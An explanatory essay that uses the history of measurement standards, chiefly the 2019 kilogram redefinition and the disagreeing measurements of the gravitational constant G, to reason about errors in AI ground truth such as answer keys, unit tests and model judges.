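# What the revision of fixed measurement standards teaches about AI ground truth

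## What a reference value is, in measurement and in AI

Metrology is the science of measurement. Much of it concerns references, which are the objects, constants and procedures people use to check other things, from kitchen scales to satellite clocks. Some references that looked permanent have changed. In 2019 metrologists stopped defining the kilogram by a metal cylinder and defined it by a constant of nature instead. The accepted value of the gravitational constant, G, has changed several times because careful experiments have produced different results.

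Artificial intelligence also uses references. To find out whether a language model can do algebra, researchers compare its answers with an answer key. To train it to write software, they run its code against tests. Practitioners call these references ground truth. The fuller term, designated ground truth, covers the labels, answers, tests or checkers that people treat as correct for a given purpose, and makes clear that someone chose them. A reference set is a collection of items with designated ground truth. Recent audits of such sets have found many wrong answers.

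### The vocabulary, with a kitchen scale

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains the field's standard dictionary. A kitchen scale illustrates the terms that matter here.

Suppose a cook wants to know the mass of the flour in a bowl. That mass is the measurand, which the JCGM's *measurand* entry defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The intention matters because an instrument may measure something else. If the flour has absorbed water in a damp cupboard, the scale weighs the flour and water together. The entry gives the example of a steel rod. An engineer wants its length at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C, so even a flawless reading has to be corrected for thermal expansion to give the measurand.

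The true value is whatever value fits the definition of the measurand. According to the JCGM's *true quantity value* entry, it is unknowable in practice, because the person measuring may have the wrong model of the measurement or may have made a mistake. An error is a measured value minus a reference value, so, according to the JCGM's *measurement error* entry, the error is known if the reference is a value that people have agreed to use, but not if it is the true value.

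Now the cook borrows a certified 500 g weight and puts it on the scale five times. The display shows 502, 503, 503, 504 and 503 g, which averages 3 g above the certified value. The scatter of about a gram is random error, and averaging reduces it. The 3 g excess is systematic error. It repeats in the same direction, so a thousand more weighings would still average about 503 g. People can correct for a systematic error once they know about it, but JCGM points out that both the error and its causes may be unknown.

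The cook has just begun a calibration, which JCGM describes in two steps. The first relates the values of the standards to what the instrument displays, and the second uses that relation to turn a later display into a result. A single weight fixes only one point of the relation. If the scale adds 3 g to everything, a display of 253 g means 250 g of flour. If it reads 0.6 per cent too high, the same display means about 251.5 g. The cook needs a second weight to tell which error the scale has.

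A careful result therefore comes with a statement of how far off it might be, usually the standard uncertainty, which is the estimated standard deviation of the result. Physicists write 250.0(5) g for 250.0 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 g. *Standard Uncertainty and Relative Standard Uncertainty*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to read this. If the possible values roughly follow a bell curve and the uncertainty is itself a reliable estimate, the range from 249.5 to 250.5 g covers about 68 per cent of the values one could reasonably attribute to the flour. Even the definition of uncertainty is disputed. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that its working groups could not agree on a plainer wording, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", and the draft of the next dictionary keeps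 the older, mathematical one.

The cook has reason to believe the weight because of traceability, a documented chain of calibrations with an uncertainty at each link. The firm that issued the certificate compared the weight with a better mass standard, whose keepers had compared it with a still better one, and so on back to a realization of the kilogram. (A realization is a physical procedure that produces the unit as defined, always with some uncertainty.) But the JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry warns that traceability does not guarantee "an absence of mistakes", and it requires the record to show when each reference was in use.

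The date matters because references change. Suppose that after certification somebody dropped the weight and chipped 3 g off it. If the scale reads 6 g too high, the cook sees an error of only 3 g and corrects by that amount, so every later result is 3 g too heavy. Weighing the damaged weight again will never reveal this. The cook's certainty is inherited confidence, which means it rests on an unexamined assumption that the reference is correct.

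### Three ways for a reference to be fixed

A chain of calibrations has to end at a reference that scientists treat as fixed. These references are fixed in different ways, and what it would mean for one to be wrong depends on how it is fixed.

CERN's *Lock the Planck* recounts that until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum–iridium cylinder kept near Paris, so the cylinder could not have the wrong mass. If it had lost a speck of metal, it would still have weighed exactly one kilogram, and the mass of everything else in kilograms would have risen slightly. Its users could call it a poor standard if it drifted against its copies, but not an inaccurate one.

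The speed of light is a number fixed by agreement. Physicists used to measure it in metres defined by the light of a krypton lamp. By 1983 their results agreed so well that the krypton metre had become the main limit on accuracy, according to that year's resolution, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The delegates kept the value recommended in 1975, 299,792,458 metres per second, partly for the convenience of astronomers and surveyors, and defined the metre by it. BIPM's *SI unit* page now defines one metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If a laboratory now measures a different speed, the error is in its own metre or clock. The agreed number could still have been a bad choice, because a careless one would have made the metre noticeably longer or shorter than the old one, and surveyors would have had to redo their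 figures.

G, which sets the strength of gravity between two masses, is a measured estimate. NIST's wall chart *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) lists the speed of light as "exact" and G as 6.674 30(15) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The digits in parentheses give the uncertainty, about 22 parts per million. A task group of CODATA, a committee of the International Science Council, publishes recommended values like this one, each a best current estimate with an uncertainty. NIST (2021) describes the method as a least-squares adjustment of all the relevant theory and experiment, repeated every four years. Roughly, the group looks for the set of constants that leaves the smallest total squared disagreement with the data, giving more weight to more precise results.

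Metrologists assume that a fundamental constant such as G, the gravitational constant, has a single true value, so the published value can be wrong in the ordinary sense of being some way from the true one. The published uncertainty can be wrong too. If it is too small, people who rely on the value have no reason to recheck it, which arguably does more harm than publishing an inaccurate value with a realistic uncertainty.

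A reference can also change from one of these kinds to another. Robinson and Zyla (2025), in a table of constants for particle physicists, note that the Planck constant and three others now have defined values, as the speed of light already did. In the same revision, two constants of electromagnetism, the permittivity and permeability of free space, stopped being exact. Anyone still using an old table would wrongly assign them zero uncertainty.

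### Designated ground truth in AI

The dictionary's closest term to designated ground truth is "conventional value", which JCGM defines as a value "attributed by agreement to a quantity for a given purpose". One example is the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 m/s². Gravity varies slightly from place to place, but the standard figure is used where a common value matters more than a local one. According to the notes to the entry, a conventional value is sometimes an estimate of a true value, and it is generally accepted as having a suitably small uncertainty, which may be zero. An answer key fits this description well, but somebody has to check whether its uncertainty is suitably small.

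In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish annotators from evaluators, two roles that the literature often confuses. An annotator labels a test item before any system attempts it, for instance by marking the right option in a multiple-choice question. An evaluator judges what the system produced, for instance by rating a poem. Either may be a person or an AI model. Test designers need an evaluator when no annotator has supplied a good answer in advance and no mathematical rule defines one.

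Designated ground truth has three main uses. In grading, researchers score a system against it. In training, developers have a model attempt a task many times and adjust it towards the attempts that earn a reward. The reward often comes from a verifier, which is a program, model or proof checker that automatically decides whether an output counts as correct. In fact-checking, a person or a system compares a claim with a trusted document, or with a label such as "supported" or "refuted". A faulty item can lead to a wrong score in grading, a reward for a wrong answer in training, or a true statement being marked false in fact-checking.

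| Designated ground truth | What settles "correct" | Main uses | Kind of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People assign each item a category or a judgement | Grading, training, fact-checking | Estimate, unless the labelling rules define the category |
| Answer keys | The output matches a stored answer | Grading, training reward | Usually an estimate |
| Unit tests | Code gives the expected outputs on chosen inputs | Grading, training reward | Estimate of whether the code does its job |
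| Model judges | Another AI model rates or compares outputs | Grading, training reward, fact-checking | Estimate, or a defining object if the score means "what this judge prefers" |
| Proof checkers | Every step follows the rules of a formal system | Grading, training reward | Agreed rules for the proof; a human judgement for the wording of the theorem |

Some reference values in AI are purely conventional. If a company's policy counts any message with a payment link as spam, then labeling such a message as spam is correct for that company's purposes, even if the policy is foolish. Proof checkers also rely mostly on convention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that mathematical claims rest on proof rather than physical experiment, and a checker applies rules that logicians have laid down. It checks the proof of the statement someone typed in. A person still has to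 decide whether that statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind, which is a question about the measurand.

A model judge can define a scale, as the old cylinder did. If a benchmark's score means the share of answers that one named model prefers, later scores can change when the model's owner updates it, even if the systems under test have not changed. More often, people use the judge to estimate something else, such as helpfulness, and then its biases are systematic errors. Carro and colleagues mention two such biases. A judge tends to favour its own outputs, which is why it should ideally come from a different model family, and its judgments can depend on the order in which answers appear. Repeating the comparison with the same judge and the same answer order does not remove either error.

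Most of the rest are estimates. A radiologist's label estimates whether the patient has the disease. The key to a chemistry question records what its writer believed the answer to be. Unit tests check a program on a few of its possibly infinite inputs, and the expected outputs may themselves be wrong. Each of these could carry a stated uncertainty, like the (15) after G, but an answer key normally lists only one answer per item. Researchers often attach confidence intervals to scores, a practice Carro and colleagues endorse, but those intervals describe random variation in the results and don't account for wrong entries in the key, which stay wrong on every run. Carro and colleagues also warn that practitioners may confuse the criterion they care about with the metric that stands in for it. Here the metric is agreement with the key, but most readers take a score to measure correctness.

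One difficulty with borrowing metrologists' terms is that labels such as "cat" and "refuted" are not quantities. According to the *measurement* entry in the JCGM's current dictionary, measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", which have names but no size or order. Metrologists are working on this gap. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own entries for uncertainty, calibration and traceability. The committee's working group on uncertainty also held a workshop on AI in November 2025.

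The ideas carry over reasonably well. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) entry for *systematic examination error* gives an example in which the right category is B. One set of 29 examinations gives B eight times, C nine times, D eight times and E four times. Another set of 29 gives B sixteen times, C nine times and E four times. The D errors did not recur, so they do not count as systematic. The C and E errors recurred in the same numbers. A laboratory that repeated the work and trusted whatever recurred would have kept them.

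Anyone who builds or relies on these references faces three questions. When they cannot look up the truth behind designated ground truth, should they treat it as a definition or as an estimate that needs an uncertainty? How should they revise it once they find errors, given that changing the key makes new scores hard to compare with old ones? And how can they avoid inherited confidence when, as with the chipped weight, every check uses the same reference?

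## The kilogram: how a defining object was replaced

The International Prototype of the Kilogram, a metal cylinder that BIPM keeps at Sèvres, defined the unit from 1889 until 20 May 2019 (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022, *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition*). Because its mass was exact by definition, evidence that it was unreliable had to come from other objects.

### A drift that nobody could assign

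Many countries held copies of the prototype and occasionally sent them to Sèvres for comparison. The third round of weighings, from 1989 to 1991, showed that the masses of the prototype and its copies had diverged. Schwartz, a metrologist at Germany's national institute, the PTB, puts the divergence at about 50 micrograms (µg) in roughly a century and reports that it raised doubts about the prototype's stability. Fifty micrograms is 5 parts in 10⁸ of a kilogram, about the mass of a small grain of sand.

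The weighings could not show which object had changed, because a balance measures only the difference between two masses. Suppose a copy that once matched the prototype is now 50 µg heavier. The copy may have picked up 50 µg of dirt, the prototype may have lost 50 µg of metal, or both may have gained mass, the copy by 50 µg more. Officially the copy had gained, because the prototype defined the kilogram. If six copies agree with one another but differ from the prototype, the prototype seems more likely to have changed. But cylinders of the same alloy, washed in the same way, may well drift together, and the weighings could not detect a drift shared by the prototype and all its copies.

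Further down the chain, metrologists could find such an error because they had a higher reference to consult. BIPM seldom used the prototype and calibrated other people's weights against its own working standards. In 2014 its staff took the prototype out for a special calibration campaign. According to a 2015 resolution published by BIPM, the mass unit kept by the working standards had shifted by 35 µg in 22 years. BIPM undertook to update the certificates it had issued for 1 kg standards between 2003 and 2013. The laboratories holding those certificates had properly documented traceability, but their values were still off because nobody had checked the working standards against the prototype for two decades.

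### Two routes from the Planck constant to a mass

Metrologists replaced the cylinder with the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of a photon to its frequency. The unit of h, the joule second, is a kilogram times a square metre per second. The metre and the second already had definitions, so setting a value for h defines the kilogram. A laboratory still needs an experiment to determine the mass of a real object from h, and metrologists have two unrelated methods.

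One method is the Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against the force on a coil of wire in a magnetic field. Operators pass a current I through the coil until the magnetic force supports the weight. If the object has mass m, gravity has local strength g, the field has strength B and the wire has length L, then mg = BLI. Nobody can measure BL directly with enough accuracy, so the operators eliminate it with a second measurement. They remove the object and move the coil through the same field at a steady speed v, which induces a voltage U = BLv. Combining the two equations gives mgv = UI, which equates mechanical power with electrical power. For a 1 kg object and a coil speed of 2 mm per second, each side is about 0.02 watts.

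Two quantum effects then bring in h. In a Josephson device, the voltage is a known frequency times a whole number times h/2e, where e is the charge of the electron. In a quantum Hall device, the resistance is h/e² divided by a whole number. The operators find the current from the voltage it produces across a resistor, so UI amounts to two voltages multiplied together and divided by a resistance. The charge e cancels, which gives

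m = h n f₁ f₂ / (4 g v)

where f₁ and f₂ are the Josephson frequencies and n collects the whole numbers and the known calibration ratios. Lasers supply the speed, and a gravimeter supplies g.

The other route runs through a silicon sphere of about 1 kg. Kuramoto, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of the kilogram using 28Si-enriched spheres at NMIJ*, describe how Japan's national institute does this. In effect they count the atoms and multiply by the mass of one. Silicon atoms form a lattice of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to a cube. Dividing the sphere's volume V by the volume of one cube, a³, gives the number of cubes, and therefore 8V/a³ atoms, about 2 × 10²⁵. Other experiments give the mass of a silicon atom relative to an electron, Ar(Si)/Ar(e). The electron's own mass is 2Rh/(cα²), where c is the speed of light and R and α are the Rydberg and fine-structure constants, which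 physicists know very accurately from work on atoms. Putting these together,

m = (2Rh / cα²) × (Ar(Si) / Ar(e)) × (8V / a³).

The formula is hard to apply in practice. Natural silicon is a mixture of three isotopes, and uncertainty about their proportions limits the accuracy of the average atomic mass to about 1 part in 10⁷. An international collaboration therefore made crystals in which silicon-28 accounts for more than 99.99 per cent of the atoms, compared with 92 per cent in natural silicon, and reduced the uncertainty to about 1 part in 10⁸. A film of oxide, carbon compounds and water also coats the sphere, and Kuramoto and colleagues have to add its mass, about 100 µg, to that of the core. They probe the film with X-rays at 52 points and with polarised light at 2,436, and measure the sphere's diameter in 1,450 directions. Their final standard uncertainty is 23 µg.

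These experiments can go wrong in very different ways. A misaligned coil or a wrong value for local gravity affects a Kibble balance but not a count of the atoms in a silicon sphere, while a misjudged oxide film on the sphere affects only the count. Ten Kibble balances might agree because they share a flaw, but a shared flaw is a much less likely explanation when a balance and a sphere agree.

The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) built this into its conditions for the change, which Stock (2015) lists in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*. At least three independent experiments, including work of both types, had to give consistent values of h with standard uncertainties no larger than 5 parts in 10⁸, and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸. The committee also wanted the mass standards in those experiments compared as directly as possible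 with the prototype. This mattered because before 2019 both routes ran in reverse, and laboratories used a mass traced to the prototype to measure h. The 35 µg shift in BIPM's working standards is 3.5 parts in 10⁸, and a laboratory that took its mass from them would have passed some of it on to h. Results from balances and spheres could have agreed perfectly and still shared that error, because both started from the same weights.

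### Fixing the number

By 2017 the experiments met the committee's limits on uncertainty, but their results did not agree well. Some of the eight available values of h differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, according to *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026). CODATA combined them in a special adjustment outside its regular schedule. The minutes, *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* (Wood and Pachucki, 2017), record that a sphere cut from a new PTB crystal gave a value about 29 parts in 10⁹ above the results from Canada and Japan, with a stated uncertainty of only 12 parts in 10⁹, and that nobody had found the reason. The best fit to all the data had an uncertainty of 6 parts in 10⁹. The group expanded this by a factor of about 1.7, to 10 parts in 10⁹, to bring the disagreements to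 an acceptable level.

The new definition then adopted the resulting number without its uncertainty, setting h at exactly 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Wood and Pachucki record that the group chose the number of digits to keep the prototype at 1 kg. Because the laboratories had measured h in old kilograms, the size of the unit did not jump. If the delegates had picked a number one part per million higher, the new kilogram would have been one part per million smaller, and the measured mass of every object would have risen by the same proportion.

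A definition can thus rest on conflicting data. The conflict no longer showed in the value of the Planck constant, h, once that value was made exact, but it reappeared when laboratories tried to make kilograms from it.

### Where the uncertainty went

Before the change, the prototype's mass was exact and the Planck constant, h, had an uncertainty of 10 parts in 10⁹. Afterwards h was exact, and the prototype had a mass of 1 kg with a standard uncertainty of 10 µg, the same 10 parts in 10⁹. No weight needed a new value, but BIPM told laboratories to add the 10 µg to the uncertainty of every kilogram standard, including those it had calibrated before the change.

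The magnetic permeability of free space, µ₀, lost its exact value in the same revision. The old definition of the ampere had set it at 4π × 10⁻⁷ newtons per square ampere. It now equals 2αh/(ce²). The constants h, c and e are exact and α is measured, so µ₀ takes its uncertainty from α. CCEM (2017), the committee for electricity and magnetism, put that uncertainty at about 2.3 parts in 10¹⁰.

The revision also changed the electrical units slightly. Since 1990, laboratories had used conventional values for the two constants in the Kibble balance derivation, 483,597.9 gigahertz per volt for 2e/h and 25,812.807 ohms for h/e². Once h and e had exact values, these became 483,597.848 4… and 25,812.807 459…. A Josephson device's voltage is inversely proportional to 2e/h, so the lower number raises the stated voltage by 0.1067 parts per million. The stated resistance rises by 0.0178 parts per million.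 NPL (2019), Britain's national measurement laboratory, gave its customers the same two figures. The next certificate for a perfectly stable 10-volt standard therefore showed a value about a millionth of a volt higher.

According to BIPM, the committees that chose the 1990 values wanted numbers unlikely to need significant change, and assigned them uncertainties of 4 parts in 10⁷ for the volt and 2 parts in 10⁷, later reduced to 1, for the ohm. Both steps fell well within those limits. CCEM also published a rule that let owners wait for the next routine calibration if their instrument's expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard uncertainty, was at least 2.5 times the step. At that limit, the step would reduce the confidence that an interval covered the right value from 95 to 87 per cent.

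### An agreed kilogram

In principle, any national laboratory with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere could now produce its own kilogram. But Davidson and Stock (2021) explain in *Beginning of a new phase of the dissemination of the kilogram* that experiments in 2017 implied kilograms up to 70 µg apart. That is more than the prototype and its copies had diverged in a century. A country switching to its own realization might have introduced a larger discrepancy than the one the redefinition was meant to fix.

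The CCM therefore planned the change in three phases. From May 2019 until 1 February 2021, laboratories continued to trace mass to the prototype, with the extra 10 µg of uncertainty. Since then they have used a consensus value, an agreed mean of the available realizations. In the final phase, which has not begun, laboratories whose experiments agree well enough will issue calibrations based on their own realizations.

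To reach the consensus value, BIPM organises a comparison every few years and takes the weighted mean of the laboratories' results as a reference value, giving more weight to more precise experiments. CCM then takes the unweighted mean of the last three reference values. At first, these included older results from a 2014 weighing of the prototype, which was then 1 kg by definition, and a trial comparison in 2016. The table gives the inputs reported in Stock and Davidson, Davidson and Stock, and CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2023* (2023). Each figure is an offset from the mass unit that BIPM maintains based on the prototype.

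| In force from | Three inputs (µg) | Plain mean (µg) | Adopted mass of the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | 0 (2014), +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019) | −2.1 | 1 kg − 2 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021) | −7.2 | 1 kg − 7 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021), −10.7 (2024) | −14.9 | 1 kg − 12 µg |

The published value in the last row is about 3 µg from the calculated mean because CCM used a rule in 2026 that lets it limit any change to 5 µg. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that the limit keeps the value stable as experiments evolve and laboratories join or leave.

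The table also shows a side effect of averaging over several years. From 2019 to 2024, the comparison results moved back towards the prototype, from −18.8 to −10.7 µg, but the consensus value moved away from it, mainly because the old inputs of 0 and +12.4 µg dropped out. Someone who saw only the published consensus values might wrongly conclude that the experimental results were also moving away from the prototype.

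All three consensus values carry a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, which CCM assigned by judgement. In 2026 the statistical uncertainty of the mean was 4.7 µg. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that 20 µg reflects what a mature experiment achieves and is large enough to bring the most precise experiments into agreement. The larger figure seems right, because 4.7 µg would be valid only if the laboratories' errors were independent and honestly stated, and their disagreement was a reason to doubt that.

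Mass calibration still relies heavily on metal cylinders. BIPM links one comparison to the next through twelve platinum–iridium working standards, and after the 35 µg episode it changed how it uses them. Six are used for routine calibrations. Three more are used once a year to check those six, and the last three only once every five years, after washing, so that staff can detect wear from handling. In Japan, Kuramoto and colleagues report, the national copy of the prototype is assigned its value from the consensus and is the reference for 65 accredited calibration laboratories, which issued about 67,000 certificates in the 2024 fiscal year. Few of their customers could notice a change of 5 µg in a kilogram. NMIJ (2026), the Japanese institute, has told users that it will not correct older certificates.

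### The 2024 comparison

By 2023 the arrangement looked likely to last longer than its designers had hoped. In *Report from the CCM Task Group on the Phases for the Dissemination*, Davidson (2023) told the committee that uncertainties were improving but agreement was "not getting significantly better". The committee then asked laboratories to investigate their disagreements directly, instead of only refining their own apparatus.

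*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the next comparison, CCM.M-K8.2024, which ran from 2024 to 2025. Six of the ten laboratories used Kibble balances, one used a Chinese variant called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. Each laboratory used its own experiment to find the mass of one or two 1 kg weights, then sent them to BIPM. Staff there compared the weights with one another and with a common standard, mostly in a vacuum, and combined 468 measured differences. If two laboratories had realized the same kilogram, their weights would show the same offset from BIPM's unit.

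The results passed the consistency test. For each laboratory, the analysts divided the distance from the weighted mean by the laboratory's stated uncertainty and squared it. The sum was 5.5, well below the cut-off of 16.9. But the test is easier to pass when many participants have large uncertainties, because their results can lie far from the mean and add little to the total. The 2019 results had also passed, even though the two most precise laboratories, Canada's NRC and Germany's PTB, disagreed with each other. In 2024, NRC's result contributed about half of the total. It was 20.2 µg above the reference value, just outside its expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg.

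The narrowing gap between those two laboratories' results is more persuasive. The results were 50 µg apart in 2021, with a combined uncertainty of 18 µg, and 28 µg apart in 2024. The gap narrowed partly because PTB had found that its software for analysing X-ray spectra sometimes overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen in the film on its spheres. Correcting this added about 15 µg to the calculated mass of each sphere. Stock and colleagues report that the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. The error was systematic, and other laboratories' results had indicated a problem for years.

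The old reference values nevertheless went into the 2026 consensus uncorrected. PTB had about a third of the weight in 2019 and a little over a quarter in 2021. If the fault was about the same size in those years, correcting it would move the three-comparison mean from −14.9 µg to roughly −12 µg, the value CCM reached by capping the change. This estimate is rough and the match is a coincidence, but the case suggests that limiting sudden revisions can protect users from errors in the latest calculation as well as delay real improvements.

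Two weights from China's national institute should have shown the same offset, but their offsets differed by 195 µg, and the discrepancy has no explanation. The institute found nothing wrong with its measurements and agreed with BIPM to withdraw the outlying result. The published report still lists that result in its tables, so readers can see what the organisers left out.

The consensus value remained in use after the pass in 2024. Before ending its use, CCM requires at least five experiments to agree with the reference value in two successive comparisons. At least three of them must have uncertainties of 20 µg or less, and both methods must be represented. The latest consensus value must also lie within 5 µg of the latest reference value. PTB's 2021 result lay 31 µg from that year's reference value, more than twice its stated uncertainty, which is a good reason to require a second successful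 comparison. According to Kuramoto and colleagues, the next comparison is due in 2027, and detailed discussion of individual realizations will follow it.

### What carries over to other references

The kilogram's history suggests that a reference can be treated as a definition when it is used and as an estimate when it is checked. For 130 years people had to treat the prototype as exact when they calibrated weights, and that worked. Metrologists who wanted to know whether it was still a good standard had to treat it as an object that could change, and they needed evidence from outside its family of copies. The same seems true of an AI answer key. A team can score against the key as if it were exact, but checking it against other keys from the same source can miss errors they share, just as comparing platinum cylinders can miss a change common to all of them. A worked proof or a fresh experiment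 provides more independent evidence, as the silicon sphere did for the kilogram.

The record cannot show how often references go wrong, because it covers a single case, chosen because it is famous, and the people who ran the comparisons wrote most of the documents. Agreement between laboratories also does not prove that they are right. PTB looked for its error knowing that its results disagreed with others, and a laboratory whose results agree has less reason to look. The stakes were also unusually low. The dispute concerned a few parts in 10⁸, far less than a shopkeeper could detect, so CCM could wait years for better experiments.

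Metrologists could also stop measuring the Planck constant, h, by fixing its value. Any remaining disagreement would then be about the masses of metal weights, and a committee could manage it. Metrologists don't have this option with the gravitational constant, G, whose measurements disagree by far more.

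## The gravitational constant: careful measurements that disagree

Newton's law of gravitation gives the pull between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between their centres. The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of this pull, which is very weak between objects that fit in a laboratory. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2017), in *Invited Review Article*, calculate that two 1 kg spheres a metre apart attract each other with 67 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton). That is the weight of about 7 nanograms, and a human cell has a mass of about 1 nanogram. To measure G to one part in 100,000 with those spheres, an experimenter would have to detect a change in force smaller than a ten-thousandth of a cell's weight.

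Every wall, pump and person in the building also exerts gravity, and nothing can shield the experiment from it. According to the review *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant*, G also has no confirmed dependence on any other constant, so physicists can't measure it indirectly. They could measure the Planck constant through electrical measurements or by counting silicon atoms, but for G they have to measure the pull of objects whose masses they already know.

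Orbits alone can't be used to determine G, because they depend on G multiplied by the mass of the central body. Rothleitner and Schlamminger put the uncertainty of that product for the Earth at 2 parts in 10⁹, about 10,000 times smaller than the uncertainty of G, but calculating the Earth's mass from the product requires a value for G. Astronomers mostly need only the product, so a poor value of G has little effect on their work.

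### How a torsion balance works

Measuring the pull vertically is nearly hopeless. Rothleitner and Schlamminger imagine a 1 kg mass that stretches a spring 10 cm. A second kilogram placed a metre below it would stretch the spring another 0.67 picometres, but the tides from the Sun and Moon change the force on the spring 15,000 times as much as the second kilogram does.

A torsion balance works sideways. The experimenter hangs a beam or disk carrying small test masses from a thin fibre and places heavier field masses beside them at the same height. The fibre supports the weight, so the Earth's pull hardly matters, and a tiny horizontal force is enough to twist it. Henry Cavendish used such a balance in 1798. His result corresponds to G = 6.74 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², about 1 per cent from the modern value, according to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big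 G”* (2026). (All later values of G in this section are in the same unit, 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².)

In the free-deflection method, the field masses turn the disk until the twisted fibre resists with an equal torque, or turning force. Then κθ = GΓ, where κ is the stiffness of the fibre, θ is the angle of twist, and Γ is a number calculated from the masses and positions of all the parts. To find κ, the experimenter lets the disk swing freely and times it, since κ = I(2π/T)², where T is the period and I is the disk's moment of inertia, which depends on its mass and shape. Putting these together,

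G = I (2π/T)² θ / Γ.

An error in any of these lengths, masses, angles or times passes directly into G.

In the servo method, the experimenter adjusts the voltage V on electrodes beside the disk until the electrical torque cancels the gravitational torque and the disk stays still. The electrical torque is ½V² times the rate at which the capacitance changes with angle. The fibre's stiffness, κ, does not enter the calculation, so an error in κ would affect only the free-deflection result.

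A third method, called time of swing, measures how the period of oscillation changes when the field masses are moved. In 1995 Kuroda showed that this method is biased because a real fibre's stiffness depends slightly on how fast it twists. If friction inside the fibre causes all the damping, G comes out too high by a fraction 1/(πQ), where Q is larger the longer the disk keeps swinging. For a Q of 5,000, that is 64 parts per million (ppm). In its report on CODATA's 2010 adjustment, NIST corrected a 1982 experiment by Luther and Towler for this effect. Timing more swings would not have revealed the bias, because it is a systematic error.

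### The recommended value since 1986

In 1986 CODATA recommended 6.67259(85). About a decade later, Germany's PTB published a result roughly 0.6 per cent higher, a gap about 50 times the 1986 uncertainty. PTB's balance did not hang from a fibre, so Kuroda's effect could not explain the gap. Physics Today's *Beam balance helps settle down measurement of the gravitational constant* reported years later that the PTB group had still found no explanation.

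In its 1998 list, CODATA kept almost the same value for G and raised the uncertainty to 0.010, about twelve times the old figure. It did not throw the PTB result out or average it in. Moore (2001) put the increase at a factor of ten and noted that G had been the least accurate of the fundamental constants since Cavendish first measured it.

The table gives each revision since then. The last column divides the size of the move by the uncertainty in the previous list.

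| CODATA list | Recommended G | Relative uncertainty (ppm) | Move from previous value | Move in previous uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6.67259(85) | 127 | – | – |
| 1998 | 6.673(10) | 1,500 | +0.00041 | 0.48 |
| 2002 | 6.6742(10) | 150 | +0.0012 | 0.12 |
| 2006 | 6.67428(67) | 100 | +0.00008 | 0.08 |
| 2010 | 6.67384(80) | 120 | −0.00044 | 0.66 |
| 2014 | 6.67408(31) | 47 | +0.00024 | 0.30 |
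| 2018 | 6.67430(15) | 22 | +0.00022 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 6.67430(15) | 22 | 0 | 0 |

Each revision changed the value by less than the uncertainty stated in the previous list. This makes CODATA look cautious, and the 1998 uncertainty looks much too large, since every later value lies within 0.0013 of the 1998 one. But successive lists reuse many of the same experiments, which tends to keep the changes small. Over the whole period the value rose by 0.00171, twice the 1986 uncertainty, which would have mildly surprised anyone who took the 1986 figure at face value.

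The individual experiments have done much worse than the recommended values.

### How CODATA combines sixteen results

For both 2018 and 2022, CODATA used the same 16 measurements, the oldest from 1982. Since G is independent of the other constants, NIST explains, the group could calculate it separately as a weighted mean. Each result gets a weight of 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the influence. (The group also allows for three small correlations between related experiments.)

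Three of the 16 inputs show how this works. Their labels give the laboratory and the year. BIPM-14 comes from a torsion balance at Sèvres. For UZur-06, from Zurich, physicists weighed test masses on a beam balance with large field masses nearby, as described in *A Measurement of Newton's Gravitational Constant*. JILA-18, from Colorado, is based on how far hanging masses moved.

BIPM-14 and UZur-06 differ by 0.00129. If their errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(0.00016² + 0.00012²) = 0.00020, so the results lie about 6.4 combined standard uncertainties apart. If the stated uncertainties are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, a gap of more than two combined standard uncertainties should occur about one time in twenty, and a gap of six almost never.

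Weighting all three results by 1/u² gives a mean of 6.67444 with a standard uncertainty of 0.00009.

| Input | G | Share of the weight | Distance from the mean, in its own uncertainties | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM-14 | 6.67554(16) | 31% | +6.9 | 47.0 |
| UZur-06 | 6.67425(12) | 56% | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| JILA-18 | 6.67260(25) | 13% | −7.4 | 54.3 |

The last column adds up to chi-squared, here 103.9. If the stated uncertainties were right, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom. That number is 2 here, one less than the number of results, because the mean is calculated from the same data. The Birge ratio is the square root of chi-squared per degree of freedom and should be about 1. Here it is √(103.9/2) = 7.2, so the results scatter about seven times as widely as expected from their stated uncertainties.

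One remedy is to multiply every uncertainty by the Birge ratio. This increases the uncertainty of the mean from 0.00009 to 0.00065, so the result becomes 6.67444(65). The mean stays the same because multiplying all the uncertainties by the same number leaves the measurements' relative weights unchanged.

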